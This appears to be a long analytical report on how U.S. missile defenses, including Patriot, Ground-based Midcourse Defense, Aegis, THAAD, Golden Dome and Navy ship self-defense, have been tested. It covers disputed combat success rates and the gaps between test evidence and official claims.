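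Evidence from the ground was also thin. The Army often took a lack of reported damage as proof that Patriot had destroyed the warhead, although some units had not looked for damage and some Scuds fell in the desert or the sea. One engineer did most of the fieldwork in Saudi Arabia over 24 days, often after soldiers had filled in the craters. His draft report covered about a third of the engagements there. Davis found that a photograph in it, said to show a disabled warhead, actually showed a fuel tank. The Army also used a spreadsheet compiled from telephone calls, in which several crews had reported destroying more warheads than Iraq had launched missiles.

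At least 45 percent of the 158 Patriots fired in the war (about 71 missiles) were fired at debris or false targets and had no chance of destroying a warhead, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile in the Gulf War*. The committee also objected that the Army's evaluation team came mainly from the Patriot program office and related offices, and that the Army had paid Raytheon $520,000 to help analyze the performance of its own product.

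### The argument over the news videos

Lewis and Postol tried to make up for the missing evidence with television footage. News cameras recorded 30 frames a second, and a Scud could travel about 70 meters between frames. Since a Patriot had to explode within about 10 meters of a Scud to destroy it, the footage could reveal a large miss but could not distinguish a kill from a near miss.

For each attempt, they measured the on-screen distance between the Patriot's fireball and the Scud, and divided it by the distance the Scud moved between frames. If the result is N and the Patriot exploded close to the Scud's path, it missed by at least about (N − 1) × 70 meters. Subtracting 1 allows for the Scud's movement between the explosion and the frame that captured it. If the Patriot exploded well away from the path, it missed anyway. In one attempt over Riyadh on January 26, N was about 9, so the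 Patriot missed by at least 560 meters.

In some attempts the fireball covered the Scud, so the researchers could not judge the result this way. Instead, they checked whether a fast-falling object emerged and whether there was a flash on the ground, which they took to be the warhead exploding. They eventually judged 29 engagements, about two-thirds of the total, and scored 28 as failures and one as uncertain because the Scud might have landed outside the defended area.

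The Army and Raytheon argued that the footage could not show how well Patriot had performed. GAO's *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) lists similar objections from experts in government, industry and universities, including the slow frame rate and the difficulty of judging distance from one camera. GAO did not do its own technical review of the videos. Other critics suggested that the bright falling objects were not warheads, or that the flashes came from burning fuel.

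A panel of physicists examined these objections and rejected most of them. From about 11 kilometers up, an empty fuel tank would take 25 to 50 seconds to reach the ground, while a warhead would take about 10. The objects in the videos fell at the speed expected of warheads. The panel also noticed that the Army's 59 percent success rate implied 18 failures in the whole war, while the videos appeared to show 28 in only part of it. The count was still 19 when the panel included only engagements with a ground flash or extensive damage.

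The panel did not take its own measurements from the tapes, and one member had reservations about identifying the bright objects as warheads. Patriot's defenders replied in *Response to Science & Global Security Article* that the MIT critics set conditions for success that "virtually guarantee" a finding of failure. That objection is strongest where the critics inferred a failure because they saw no sign of the warhead breaking up, and weaker where a warhead apparently exploded on the ground.

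The true success rate remains unknown. Crews did not routinely attach data recorders to Patriot, apparently for fear of causing malfunctions, and the Army kept its scores for individual engagements secret. GAO's 9 percent is the share with strong evidence of a kill, so the real rate could be higher. The videos leave out about a third of the engagements and cannot prove that Patriot destroyed no warheads. But the ground flashes, the Army's retreat from its own figures and Israeli studies that found at most one or two kills suggest the rate was well below 59 percent.

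### Better against missiles, dangerous to aircraft

After the war, the Army improved PAC-2 and developed PAC-3, whose new interceptor destroys a missile by colliding with it. Slate's *How good are those Patriot missiles?* (2003) reports that the interceptor hit 10 of 11 targets in developmental tests but fewer than half in operational tests, mainly because of computer faults. In the Los Angeles Times' *Revamped Patriot System Downs 2 Missiles Aimed at U.S. Forces*, Philip Coyle, a former director of the test office, said that in the previous year's tests Patriot had hit its target in three of seven attempts and destroyed it in two.

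Patriot did much better when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003. The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot had engaged nine ballistic missiles, with eight confirmed successes and one probable success.

Iraq, however, fired no Scuds in that war. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Iraq fired shorter-range Ababil-100 and al Samoud missiles, FROG rockets and a cruise missile, and that upgraded PAC-2s made most of the intercepts. Shorter-range ballistic missiles generally come down more slowly. The record therefore supports confidence in Patriot against such missiles, but it provides little evidence about PAC-3 or about fast missiles that break apart.

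The Army's claim of a perfect record, nine intercepts in nine attempts, also depended on counting only the ballistic missiles that Patriot crews fired at. Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information pointed out in *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003) that an Army report documented 23 Iraqi launches, of which Patriot intercepted nine. Some of the other missiles needed no intercept, including one that blew up soon after launch.

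Friendly aircraft were also in danger. On March 23 a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, after the system misidentified it as a missile that homes in on radars. On April 2 Patriots shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Between these incidents, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar after mistaking it for an enemy radar.

The Defense Science Board found three main problems. The equipment that identifies friendly aircraft by exchanging coded radio signals worked poorly. Patriot crews received too little information from other radars and command posts to check what their own screens showed. Patriot also operated largely automatically, with crews trained to trust its software. This suits a heavy missile attack, when people have only seconds to react. But in 2003, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions while Patriot engaged nine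 ballistic missiles, so even a very small rate of error could result in deaths.

The identification problem had already appeared in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that no one had pushed through a lasting fix. The board recommended giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training. In *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, Postol hypothesized another cause, that two similar radars tracking the same aircraft could create a false missile target.

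Patriot's 2003 record shows why a single success rate is inadequate for a weapon with several uses. Its success against ballistic missiles could not show that it was safe to leave in automatic operation among friendly aircraft. The Army needed separate evidence on how often Patriot mistook friendly aircraft for threats, and the exercises had already provided some.

### An upgrade with mixed results

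In 2012 and early 2013 the Army tested a later version of Patriot's software, Post-Deployment Build 7. The test office found that Patriot performed better against some threats and worse against others than it had with the previous version, and kept the details in a classified report. It also found that training did not adequately prepare operators for complex engagements, a problem it had seen in tests of the two previous versions.

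The public summary does not explain the losses. They may have occurred because the system handles different threats with the same radar time and computer rules, so a change that helps it recognize one target can make it slower or less accurate with another. Whatever the cause, testers have to repeat tests against the earlier threats as well as try the new ones, because an upgrade may not preserve old abilities. An average score could hide a serious loss against one class of threat.

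### Ukraine and Al Udeid

Ukraine received its first Patriots in April 2023. Within weeks, a Ukrainian crew shot down a Kinzhal, a Russian ballistic missile launched from an aircraft. The Pentagon confirmed the intercept, which was valuable evidence because Russia had promoted the Kinzhal as almost impossible to stop.

In August 2025, the Pentagon's inspector general, citing the Defense Intelligence Agency, reported that Ukraine was struggling to use Patriot consistently against Russian ballistic missiles. Russia had modified some of them to maneuver instead of following a predictable path. In one June attack, Ukraine shot down only one of seven ballistic missiles. Some of the missiles may have flown outside Patriot's range, and crews may have been short of interceptors, so the result is not a clean measure of Patriot's performance. But it is a reason not to assume that Patriot's 2023 results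 still applied to the missiles Russia was using in 2025.

On June 23, 2025, Iran fired ballistic missiles at Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the response by American and Qatari crews the largest Patriot engagement in American military history. President Donald Trump said the defenders had shot down 13 of 14 missiles and let the other go because it posed no threat. Satellite images later showed damage to a dome that housed communications equipment, and the Pentagon confirmed in July that one missile had hit the base.

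Even with that correction, the reported result was far better than the evidence supports for 1991. But conditions were favorable, because Iran had warned of the attack and the crews were defending one base against a small number of missiles.

Combat supplies the real threats that test ranges lack, but testers can't choose which missiles arrive, and the people who count the intercepts often have a stake in the result. The physicists who reviewed the 1991 dispute recommended treating combat as an extension of testing, with technical staff assigned to collect the data and people from outside the program evaluating it. The test office could provide an outside evaluation of Patriot, but it has lacked access to the Army's data.

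## US missile defense: tests against small, simple attacks

Patriot protects a base or a city from missiles fired within the same region. The United States relies on a larger system, Ground-based Midcourse Defense, to protect its own territory from missiles fired across an ocean. That system has cost more than $50 billion. The test office says it can defend the country against a small number of missiles that use simple countermeasures. Officials have often described its abilities more broadly, and parts of it will go into Golden Dome, a planned national missile shield with a more ambitious purpose.

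### Hitting a warhead and picking it out

A long-range ballistic missile burns its fuel in a few minutes and releases a warhead, which coasts through space for most of the flight. The defense attacks during this coasting phase, called midcourse. Satellites detect the heat of the launch, and radars track the missile and predict its path. Soldiers then launch an interceptor from a silo in Alaska or California. Its booster rocket releases a kill vehicle, a small craft with an infrared sensor and thrusters, which destroys the warhead by colliding with it.

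Grego and Wright (2018), in *Incremental Progress but No Realistic Capability*, estimated that the kill vehicle and the target in a 2017 test approached each other at about 10 kilometers per second, about 740 kilometers above the Pacific. They wrote for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long criticized the program. A collision at that speed requires very precise guidance, but engineers can improve it by measuring errors in tests and correcting them.

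A countermeasure is anything an attacker adds to a missile to defeat the defense. A simple one is a balloon released alongside the warhead as a decoy. The balloon follows the same path as the much heavier warhead because space has no air to slow it. The kill vehicle then has to distinguish the warhead from the decoy, a task engineers call discrimination.

In the early tests, engineers gave the system a list of features they expected the warhead and decoys to have, and software compared each object with the list. This works if the predictions are right. But an enemy chooses what its warhead looks like, and could hide it in a balloon identical to the decoys. Better guidance does not help a kill vehicle that is heading for the wrong object, and the defense cannot shoot at everything. It had 44 interceptors in 2018, and five missiles, each carrying one warhead and nine convincing decoys, would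 produce 50 objects.

Hitting a lone warhead, or one flying beside an obviously different balloon, is good evidence that an interceptor can steer to its target, but very weak evidence that it can tell a warhead from a competent opponent's decoys.

### Fielding ahead of testing

In 2002, President George W. Bush issued a directive ordering the deployment, and the Missile Defense Agency received its exemption from the usual acquisition rules. *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*, a history by the Washington research institute CSIS, traces the policy to a Clinton-era commitment to defend the country against "limited ballistic missile attack."

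The agency aimed to field the first interceptors by September 2004. In February 2004, GAO reported that the agency was following most of the test office's advice about flight tests but would not finish by then. For example, the office had wanted intercepts in more parts of the Pacific. The agency planned to add five regions but use only one of them before the deadline. According to GAO's *Actions Are Needed to Enhance Testing and Accountability* (2004), half of the agency's attempts to hit a target in fiscal 2003 succeeded, and delays in building interceptors pushed later attempts back by more than 10 months.

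The agency met its fielding goal anyway. In 2005 GAO called the system's performance "uncertain and unverified" because the agency had not yet completed a successful end-to-end flight test with hardware and software like that in the silos. The interceptors failed to launch in the first two intercept attempts after the fielding date, in December 2004 and February 2005. One failed because of a software error and the other because a support arm in the silo did not retract.

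The argument for going ahead in 2004 was that no other weapon could protect American cities from a long-range missile. The argument for sending Patriot to Saudi Arabia in 1990 was similar, but an enemy then had missiles ready to fire at troops already in range. The danger was less immediate in 2004, so the agency had more reason to wait for a successful test.

The agency took a larger risk with its second type of kill vehicle, which it developed because parts for the first were becoming obsolete. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Shielded from Oversight* (2016) says the agency had planned to test the new vehicle in late 2007 and deploy it in early 2008. The test slipped to 2010, but the agency began deploying the vehicle in October 2008. The vehicle missed in its first two tests, and by then ten were in silos. The agency then stopped deliveries until a successful intercept in June 2014.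 GAO put the cost of demonstrating that the vehicle worked and repairing those already built at almost $2 billion.

The agency extends the system by declaring new capabilities operational, and it uses its own master test plan as the supporting evidence. In 2013 the defense secretary set a goal of increasing the number of interceptors by the end of 2017. GAO found that the agency met this goal and delivered a significant new set of capabilities in fiscal 2018, when it completed four of its eight planned flight tests.

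### The intercept tests

Between 1999 and early 2005 the agency made ten attempts with prototype interceptors and hit the target in five. Decoys flew with the target from the beginning, but they were easy to tell apart from the warhead. The first five tests used a balloon about two meters across that was much brighter in infrared than the warhead. In the first test, the kill vehicle was pointing the wrong way and could not detect the warhead, but it found the balloon and used it to locate the warhead nearby. The test office doubted that it would have hit the target without the balloon.

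The table lists the tests of interceptors built like those in the silos. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) has a range of more than 5,500 kilometers.

| Date | Target | Decoys | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept. 2006 | Shorter than ICBM range | None | Glancing blow, no kill |
| Sept. 2007 | Shorter than ICBM range | None | Hit |
| Dec. 2008 | Shorter than ICBM range | Failed to deploy | Hit |
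| Jan. 2010 | Shorter than ICBM range | Simple | Miss, manufacturing fault |
| Dec. 2010 | Shorter than ICBM range | Apparently some | Miss, vibration upset the guidance |
| July 2013 | Shorter than ICBM range | Apparently some | Miss, kill vehicle did not separate |
| June 2014 | Shorter than ICBM range | Some, details classified | Hit |
| May 2017 | ICBM, range up to 5,800 km | Some, easily distinguished | Hit |
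| March 2019 | ICBM | Details classified | Hit, two interceptors fired |
| Dec. 2023 | Intermediate range | Details classified | Hit |

The agency's director called the 2006 test "a total success." In 2012 the head of the test office told Congress that the kill vehicle had only grazed the warhead and would not have destroyed it. The agency still counts the test as a success, arguing in part that an intercept was not the test's main objective.

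Until 2014, no production interceptor had hit a target accompanied by working decoys. Hardware faults caused the three misses before that, so those tests gave no evidence of whether the kill vehicle would have picked the target over the decoys. The March 2019 test was the first to use a salvo, in which crews fire more than one interceptor at the same missile. Crews would normally fire this way in a real attack, but the agency had repeatedly postponed the test over 13 years, according to The National Interest's *Missile Defense in Trouble?*.

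### How the official wording changed

The test office, DOT&E, summarizes the system's abilities in a sentence or two each year. The table compares four of these summaries, from its *Ballistic Missile Defense System (BMDS)* for fiscal 2010, its fiscal 2016 and 2017 reports on the ground-based system, and its *Missile Defense System (MDS)* for fiscal 2025.

| Fiscal year | What the system has demonstrated | Attack | Stated condition |
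|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | "Limited capability" | A simple threat | None |
| 2016 | "Limited capability" | Small numbers of simple intermediate-range missiles or ICBMs from North Korea or Iran | None |
| 2017 | "Capability" | A small number of intermediate-range missiles or ICBMs with simple countermeasures | All sensors and command systems in use |
| 2025 | "Capability" | A small number of missiles with simple countermeasures and ranges over 3,000 km | All sensors in use |

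The largest change came after the test of May 2017. The fiscal 2017 edition of DOT&E's *Ballistic Missile Defense System (BMDS)* says the assessment "is upgraded from FY16." DOT&E dropped the word "limited" and the names of the two countries, and added the condition about sensors. The Japan Times (2018) described the new assessment as carefully hedged but more optimistic than earlier ones.

The 2017 hit was real progress because it involved a faster target, a new kill vehicle and a new booster. But the office had already said the system had some ability against ICBMs before the agency had ever tried to hit one. The 2017 test supplied part of the missing evidence for that claim, and the office then made a stronger one.

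The target's range was also near the minimum for an ICBM. Grego and Wright used the areas that ships had been told to avoid to calculate that it could fly at most 5,800 kilometers. A missile with that range could reach Alaska from North Korea, but not Hawaii or the mainland. To reach Los Angeles, a missile must be moving about 14 percent faster at the end of its powered flight than the 2017 target was, and to reach Washington, about 19 percent faster. Extending the test result to those missiles depends on calculation and simulation, and in 2017 the test office said the agency had no independently accredited models to support an assessment of performance, reliability or lethality.

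The current wording limits the claim. "Has demonstrated the capability" means that the system can do the job in the stated conditions, but gives no success rate. "Small number" and "simple countermeasures" exclude large attacks and convincing decoys. However, the office does not publicly define either term, so readers cannot tell where the tested conditions end.

### The agency's replies on realism

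The agency has defended its tests as realistic. Vice Admiral James Syring, then its director, told Congress that the May 2017 test was an "exact replica" of a North Korean attack, except that it was moved south for safety. Defense Daily's *Missile Defense Head Explains Test Success, Relation To Realistic Threat* reported that he confirmed the target carried decoys. He said the agency based its targets on intelligence forecasts of enemy warheads and countermeasures. He also argued that the test was harder than combat in one way, because the crew fired only one interceptor and would fire more in a real attack.

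Grego and Wright agreed that the geometry resembled a North Korean attack on Alaska. They objected to almost everything else:

- The agency's own video showed a steady warhead, lit by the sun, next to objects of clearly different brightness. A real warhead might wobble or tumble, which would make its infrared signal flicker, and an enemy might attack at night.
- A sea-based radar stood in for two radars in Alaska that see much less detail, so the defense may have had better information for picking out the warhead than it would have in war.
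- Operators knew roughly when and where the target would be launched and what it would look like, as Union of Concerned Scientists' *May 2017 Missile Defense Test Was Not Held Under Real-World Conditions* adds.

They also thought an attack on Alaska was unlikely because North Korean missiles were so inaccurate. Even if half the warheads landed within 10 kilometers of their aim point, one warhead would have less than a 1 percent chance of disabling all the interceptors at Fort Greely. This objection is weaker, because the same method gives about a 12 percent chance of hitting the main part of Anchorage, a risk no government would ignore.

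The disagreement is about what countermeasures a country like North Korea would use. If its first long-range missiles carry crude decoys or none, tests with crude decoys are fair. But American intelligence analysts judged in 1999 that a country able to build such a missile would have many ways to disguise the warhead. Syring did not publicly identify the forecasts he relied on, so outsiders cannot check whether they justify testing against easier targets.

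The agency has since fixed part of the radar problem. A new radar in Alaska, built to tell warheads from decoys, tracked a target resembling an ICBM in June 2025 and passed the data to the ground-based system, which simulated an intercept. The Space Force took over the radar in February 2026.

### Whether officials and budgets kept to the limit

In October 2025 the film *A House of Dynamite* showed American interceptors failing to stop a nuclear missile headed for Chicago. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Frets Over ‘A House of Dynamite’ Doomsday Scenario* (2025) reported that the Missile Defense Agency had disputed the scenario in an internal memo. According to a letter from Senator Edward Markey's office (2025), the agency claimed in the memo a "100% accuracy rate in testing for more than a decade." Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, replied that the interceptors' kill vehicles had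 hit their targets in only 55 percent of 20 tests since 1999.

Both figures are arithmetically correct. The agency's decade begins just after the 2013 miss and includes four intercept tests, all hits. Leaving out the early prototypes is reasonable, because engineers later corrected their faults. But four tests are too few to establish a high success rate, since a system that worked half the time would have a one in 16 chance of hitting in all four. The four tests also used different versions of the interceptor. No public test has included convincing decoys, so neither figure applies to an attack that uses them.

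Collins (2026), the agency's current director, described the ground-based system to Congress in April as a defense against "long-range rogue missile threats," which is close to the limit the test office gives. He added that the agency had recently deployed improvements in discrimination against "more complex threats with countermeasures." The test office has not yet extended its public assessment to such threats.

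Spending on hardware went further beyond the test evidence than most official statements did. Officials limited their claims about the system, but the Pentagon did not limit its interceptor purchases to match. GAO counted more than $194 billion for the Missile Defense Agency's work between 2002 and 2022, and reported that the agency carried out three of nine planned ground tests in fiscal 2022. In 2017, after Congress cut the budget for a new kill vehicle, the agency cut 94 percent of that year's work on whether the vehicle would destroy what it hit, but continued to install interceptors.

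### What the test office found in fiscal 2025

The fiscal 2025 report covers the whole network of missile defenses, including the ground-based system. The test office found that the agency often sacrifices realism in flight tests to show that a specific new feature works. Such tests are useful to engineers and easier to pass, but they provide less evidence of how the defenses would perform in a real attack and less of the data needed to check the simulations.

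Enemies are also developing missiles faster than the agency can build targets and computer models to represent them, a problem the office has reported every year since fiscal 2021. The office recommends targets with features that testers can vary, so they can explore a range of possible threats instead of relying on one forecast. Such targets would suit the discrimination problem, because the defense cannot know in advance which disguise an enemy will choose.

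Simulation was supposed to cover the attacks that are too large or expensive to stage. DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)* for fiscal 2024 reported that more than 90 percent of the models of individual weapons and sensors used in ground tests were accredited. Accredited models were missing for, among other things, newer enemy missiles and the debris left by an intercept, which can confuse sensors looking for the next warhead. The Missile Defense Agency had been building a detailed digital simulation of the entire network, but it removed the funding in fiscal 2024 and did not restore it in 2025. DOT&E says it cannot fully assess the network's effectiveness without one.

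In December 2024 the office disapproved the agency's master test plan because the plan lacked the resources for future flight tests. Two ships that collect data far out at sea were nearing the end of their service lives. The agency then received full funding to replace one ship and partial funding to replace the other, which the office said resolved one of its main objections. The new ships will not be fully ready until fiscal 2030 and 2031. The agency continued testing and fielding upgrades despite the disapproval.

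The tests have also mostly left out cyberattacks. When an Army team looked for weaknesses in the ground-based system in 2017, the agency barred it from critical parts of the network, and the team learned of the restrictions only as the test began. Eight years later, the test office still reported that no one had rigorously tested the full network against cyberattacks in realistic conditions.

### Aegis, THAAD and the war with Iran

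Two other systems defend troops and allies against shorter-range missiles. Aegis is a radar and missile system on Navy ships, and Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD) is an Army system that intercepts missiles near the end of their flight. Both also work by colliding with the target, and they have better test records than the ground-based system. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* lists 59 hits in 74 attempts for the three systems together since 2001. That combined rate of 80 percent is higher than the ground-based system's own rate, as that system contributed relatively few of the hits.

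Congress required the agency to test the newest Aegis interceptor against a "simple" ICBM by the end of 2020, to learn whether Aegis could also help defend the United States (Mostly Missile Defense, *Updated Tables of Intercept Test*, 2018). The interceptor, designed for shorter-range missiles, hit its target on November 16, 2020. Defense Daily's *DOT&E Says Top Missile Defense Challenge Is Using Realistic Threat Stand-Ins* describes the test's purpose as evaluating feasibility, and one hit on a simple target is enough for that. In its fiscal 2025 description of Aegis, the test office added "a limited number" of long-range missiles to the threats the system defends against. But the office still reports that the regional defenses have demonstrated capability only against missiles with ranges up to 4,000 kilometers.

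The defenses then faced attacks in combat that were larger than any test. Iran fired more than 100 ballistic missiles at Israel in April 2024 and more than 200 that October, and attacked again in June 2025 and March 2026. During the April 2024 attack, two American destroyers made the first Aegis intercepts of ballistic missiles in combat. Collins told Congress that crews had fired hundreds of THAAD interceptors, and that the defenses had saved thousands of lives and were performing "exactly as intended."

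The test office agrees that THAAD and Aegis worked against real Iranian missiles, and it considers the agency's analysis of the fighting a valuable source of ideas for future tests. The systems' performance is strong evidence that both can cope with some large attacks by regional missiles. But Collins gave no intercept rate, so readers cannot judge the defense's efficiency from the number of interceptors fired. The fighting also provides little evidence about the ground-based system, which has never faced a real attack and would have to find its target among any decoys in space.

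The war also interrupted testing. The agency canceled a THAAD flight test because units and equipment were in use, leaving no test with a THAAD interceptor between fiscal 2019 and 2027. It has also sent out software and hardware updates in response to combat. Quick fixes can save lives when the enemy changes tactics, but the test office wants operational tests of the updates too.

The agency plans to field an interim defense on Guam by 2027 "based on a successful 2024 intercept test," in Collins's words. In that test, an Aegis interceptor hit one medium-range ballistic missile. The complete Guam system is supposed to stop cruise, ballistic and hypersonic missiles from any direction, and the test office reports large gaps in the data on how its parts will work together. The 2024 hit supports fielding the interim defense, provided that commanders rely on it only against medium-range ballistic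 missiles.

### Golden Dome

In January 2025, President Trump ordered work on a much broader homeland defense, known as Golden Dome. It would combine existing systems with new sensors and weapons, including interceptors in orbit that could attack missiles soon after launch. Trump promised that it would end the missile threat to the United States "forever." By October 2026 its stated purpose was narrower, as the title of Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) indicates. A decapitation attack tries to destroy a country's leadership. Russia or China could attempt one with missiles far more advanced than the targets in past tests, so even the narrower purpose would require defending against much more than a few missiles with simple countermeasures.

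The first large Golden Dome tests took place in 2026. Lieutenant General Brian Gibson told DefenseScoop that they were meant to validate software and the links between sensors and weapons (*Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software*, 2026). It makes sense to test these first because a network that cannot pass data in time will fail against any target. Success in such a test shows that the parts can communicate, but not whether the defense can pick out a disguised warhead.

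The agency now plans test opportunities at least every three months, combining flight, ground and cyber tests. In 2012, its director told the Senate that more than one flight test of the ground-based system a year would leave too little time for analysis, and the test office agreed that about one a year was the best the agency had managed. The two positions are compatible because the quarterly events need not all be intercepts. But a faster schedule will produce better evidence only if the agency also has the targets, ships and analysts to support it.

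A new interceptor may ease the discrimination problem. Each one will carry several kill vehicles, so it can attack several suspicious objects instead of choosing one. Collins expects low-rate production to begin in 2028, two flight tests of the complete interceptor in 2029, and delivery in 2030. The law permits production to begin before these tests, but the schedule leaves little time to correct a fault like the one that kept the previous kill vehicle from a successful intercept until 2014. Two flights can also cover only a few of the disguises an enemy might use.

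## Warships and cruise missiles: models in place of the hardest targets

A warship may have only 20 seconds to stop an anti-ship cruise missile, a self-guided weapon that often flies just above the waves. The U.S. Navy cannot safely fire realistic targets straight at a crewed ship, so it tests the last few miles of this defense on an unmanned ship and simulates attacks it has never staged. The simulation is only as reliable as the live tests behind it, but for several classes of ship, the Navy lacked targets that imitated the hardest threats, canceled difficult tests, or sent ships to sea before testing them.

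*Integrated Ship Defense* (Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey, 2001) is the source of the 20-second figure. It comes from the Johns Hopkins laboratory that helped design the Navy's Ship Self-Defense System. The Earth's curvature hides a low-flying missile until it is about 10 nautical miles away, and a supersonic one can cover half a nautical mile per second. Since a person typically needs 15 seconds to decide what to do, the system has to be able to detect, track and fire automatically. The system links a ship's radars, decoys and guns with two short-range interceptors, the Rolling Airframe Missile and the Evolved Sea Sparrow Missile. Aircraft carriers use it, as do the amphibious ships that carry Marines and their aircraft. Most American destroyers use Aegis instead.

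### The three-phase method

The Navy started sharing self-defense tests among several classes of ship in 2005 and made the arrangement formal in 2008. According to DOT&E's *Air Warfare (AW) Ship Self-Defense Enterprise*, the fiscal 2022 account of the program, the method has three phases:

1. The Navy installs a ship's combat system on the Self-Defense Test Ship, an unmanned former destroyer, and launches surrogates for cruise missiles at it. The system fires real interceptors at them.
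2. The crew of a real ship, usually the first of its class, fires interceptors at surrogates under tighter safety rules.
3. Engineers run a simulation of the ship's defenses against models of enemy missiles. They check the simulation against the live firings, then use it to estimate performance against other missiles and in other conditions.

The test ship provides most of the evidence about short-range defense. Safety rules let crewed ships test their short-range defenses against only one of six categories of cruise missile, and only with restrictions, according to *Test and Evaluation*, a collection of articles from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that supports the test office. The law bars a program from using simulation alone as its operational test, so the Navy cannot skip the live phases.

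### The probability of raid annihilation

The Navy judges a ship's defenses by the probability of raid annihilation, the chance that the ship destroys or diverts every missile in an attack. A ship that stops three missiles out of four fails by this measure, because a single hit can do unacceptable damage.

Prengaman and colleagues calculate the probability in two steps. Let p be the chance that one shot defeats an incoming missile. If the ship takes M independent shots at the missile, they all fail with probability (1 − p)ᴹ, so the ship defeats the missile with probability D = 1 − (1 − p)ᴹ. If N missiles attack and the outcomes are independent, the ship defeats them all with probability Dᴺ.

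Suppose two missiles attack a ship, and each shot the ship fires has a 70 percent chance of stopping its target. With one shot at each missile, the ship stops both 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 percent of the time. With three shots at each, it stops each missile 1 − 0.3³ = 97.3 percent of the time and both 0.973² = 94.7 percent of the time. The table extends the example.

| Shots at each missile | Stops a single missile | Stops both of two | Stops all of four |
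|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 49% | 24% |
| 2 | 91% | 83% | 69% |
| 3 | 97% | 95% | 90% |
| 4 | 99% | 98% | 97% |

A ship with time for two shots at each missile looks good against one missile but would lose to four almost a third of the time. A successful test against a single missile is therefore weak evidence that the ship would survive a raid, even when the missiles are identical.

The calculation can also go wrong because shots are often not independent. If the first shot misses because the missile maneuvers in a way the interceptor's guidance cannot follow, the second and third will probably miss too. In the extreme case, where all three shots succeed or fail together, the ship stops each missile only 70 percent of the time, and it stops both 49 percent instead of 94.7 percent of the time. Dependence between the attacking missiles has the opposite effect. If the ship always stops both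 or neither, and still stops each one 97.3 percent of the time, its chance of surviving the raid rises to 97.3 percent.

A fault in the ship's own system can make every shot fail at once. If a software error blocks all launches in one raid out of ten, the ship cannot survive more than 90 percent of raids, however many interceptors it carries.

Something close to this happened in April 2016, when the Navy tested the combat system of the amphibious ship America on the test ship. According to DOT&E's *Ship Self-Defense (LHA(6))*, the Evolved Sea Sparrows failed to destroy any of the targets, and a clock synchronization problem kept the system from launching a full salvo. The test office had already warned that earlier intercepts and exploding warheads could interfere with the Rolling Airframe Missile's infrared guidance, and that a Sea Sparrow could detonate on debris before it reached its target.

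Unlike the formula, the Navy's simulation connects separate models of the radars, interceptors, decoys and attacking missiles, so an event in one can affect the others. But it can reproduce a shared failure only if its models include the cause.

### Checking the simulation against one live raid

Engineers can simulate a raid hundreds of times, but the Navy may stage it live only once. For the USS America, it planned four live raids, each with a different type of threat. The Institute for Defense Analyses worked out how much the Navy could learn by comparing such small live tests with the simulation.

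Each raid gives only one yes-or-no result for whether the ship survives, so IDA proposed also comparing intermediate measurements between live and simulated raids. In a typical raid of two missiles, with two interceptors fired at each, testers get two detection ranges, four miss distances, and four intercept ranges. A statistical model then estimates whether the results depend on the threat, on whether the raid was live or simulated, and on the combination of the two. The combination matters because the simulation could be accurate for three threats and wrong for the fourth.

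These extra measurements provide less information than the same number of independent measurements would. If a radar detects the first missile at a certain range, it will probably detect an identical missile behind it at about the same range. IDA showed the danger of ignoring this correlation by using artificial data in which the live and simulated raids did not truly differ. An analysis that treated every measurement as independent still found a statistically significant difference, while one that allowed for correlation within each raid did not.

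The opposite mistake, approving a bad simulation, is more worrying. IDA considered an error in detection range as large as the ordinary variation in the data. With 20 simulated runs per threat, the comparison would detect the error only 49 to 79 percent of the time, depending on how strongly measurements within a raid were correlated. Those figures combine all four threats, and an error that affects only one is harder to detect. Running the simulation more than about 10 times per threat helps little, because there are too few live raids to compare it with.

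IDA acknowledged another weakness in the comparison, which starts from the assumption that the simulation matches reality and is designed to detect evidence against it. When live data are scarce, failing to find a difference is weak support for the simulation, but the Navy needs evidence that the simulation is accurate before it can extend the results to missiles it never tested.

### America and the missing target

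In 2013, based on tests of similar systems on other ships, DOT&E judged America unlikely to meet its requirement for raid annihilation against all classes of cruise missile. The Navy had scheduled the test-ship firing described above for early fiscal 2015 but postponed it because of concerns that the system might perform poorly. After the firing, DOT&E credited America with some capability against older cruise missiles. The ship's performance against newer missiles would remain undetermined until the Navy completed the simulation runs.

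USS America deployed in July 2017, and the Navy finished the simulation runs in January 2018, according to DOT&E. The detailed results are classified, so the public does not know whether the simulation supported the ship's use against newer missiles.

Even simulation could not be used to assess defenses against cruise missiles that fly most of the way at subsonic speed, then drop a stage and accelerate past the speed of sound for the final attack. The Navy tried to develop a surrogate, the Multi-Stage Supersonic Target, and failed. DOT&E concluded that America's defense against such missiles could not be assessed. Separate subsonic and supersonic targets would not be an adequate substitute, because the defense also has to keep tracking the missile when it separates and changes speed.

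Missing and broken targets had affected testing of the Evolved Sea Sparrow for years. The Navy wanted the interceptor primarily to stop fast, low-flying missiles that maneuver. In a March 2005 test, the destroyer Momsen was supposed to face two supersonic maneuvering targets, one behind the other. One target failed in flight, and the interceptor did not demonstrate that it could stop the other. According to DOT&E's *Evolved Sea Sparrow Missile (ESSM)*, the interceptor's effectiveness in its primary role remained undetermined.

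The Navy fielded other ships and weapons with even less evidence. Littoral combat ships are small warships meant to operate near coasts. DOT&E reported that, as of fiscal 2022, the Navy had deployed ships of both classes, Freedom and Independence, without an operational test of their defense against cruise missiles.

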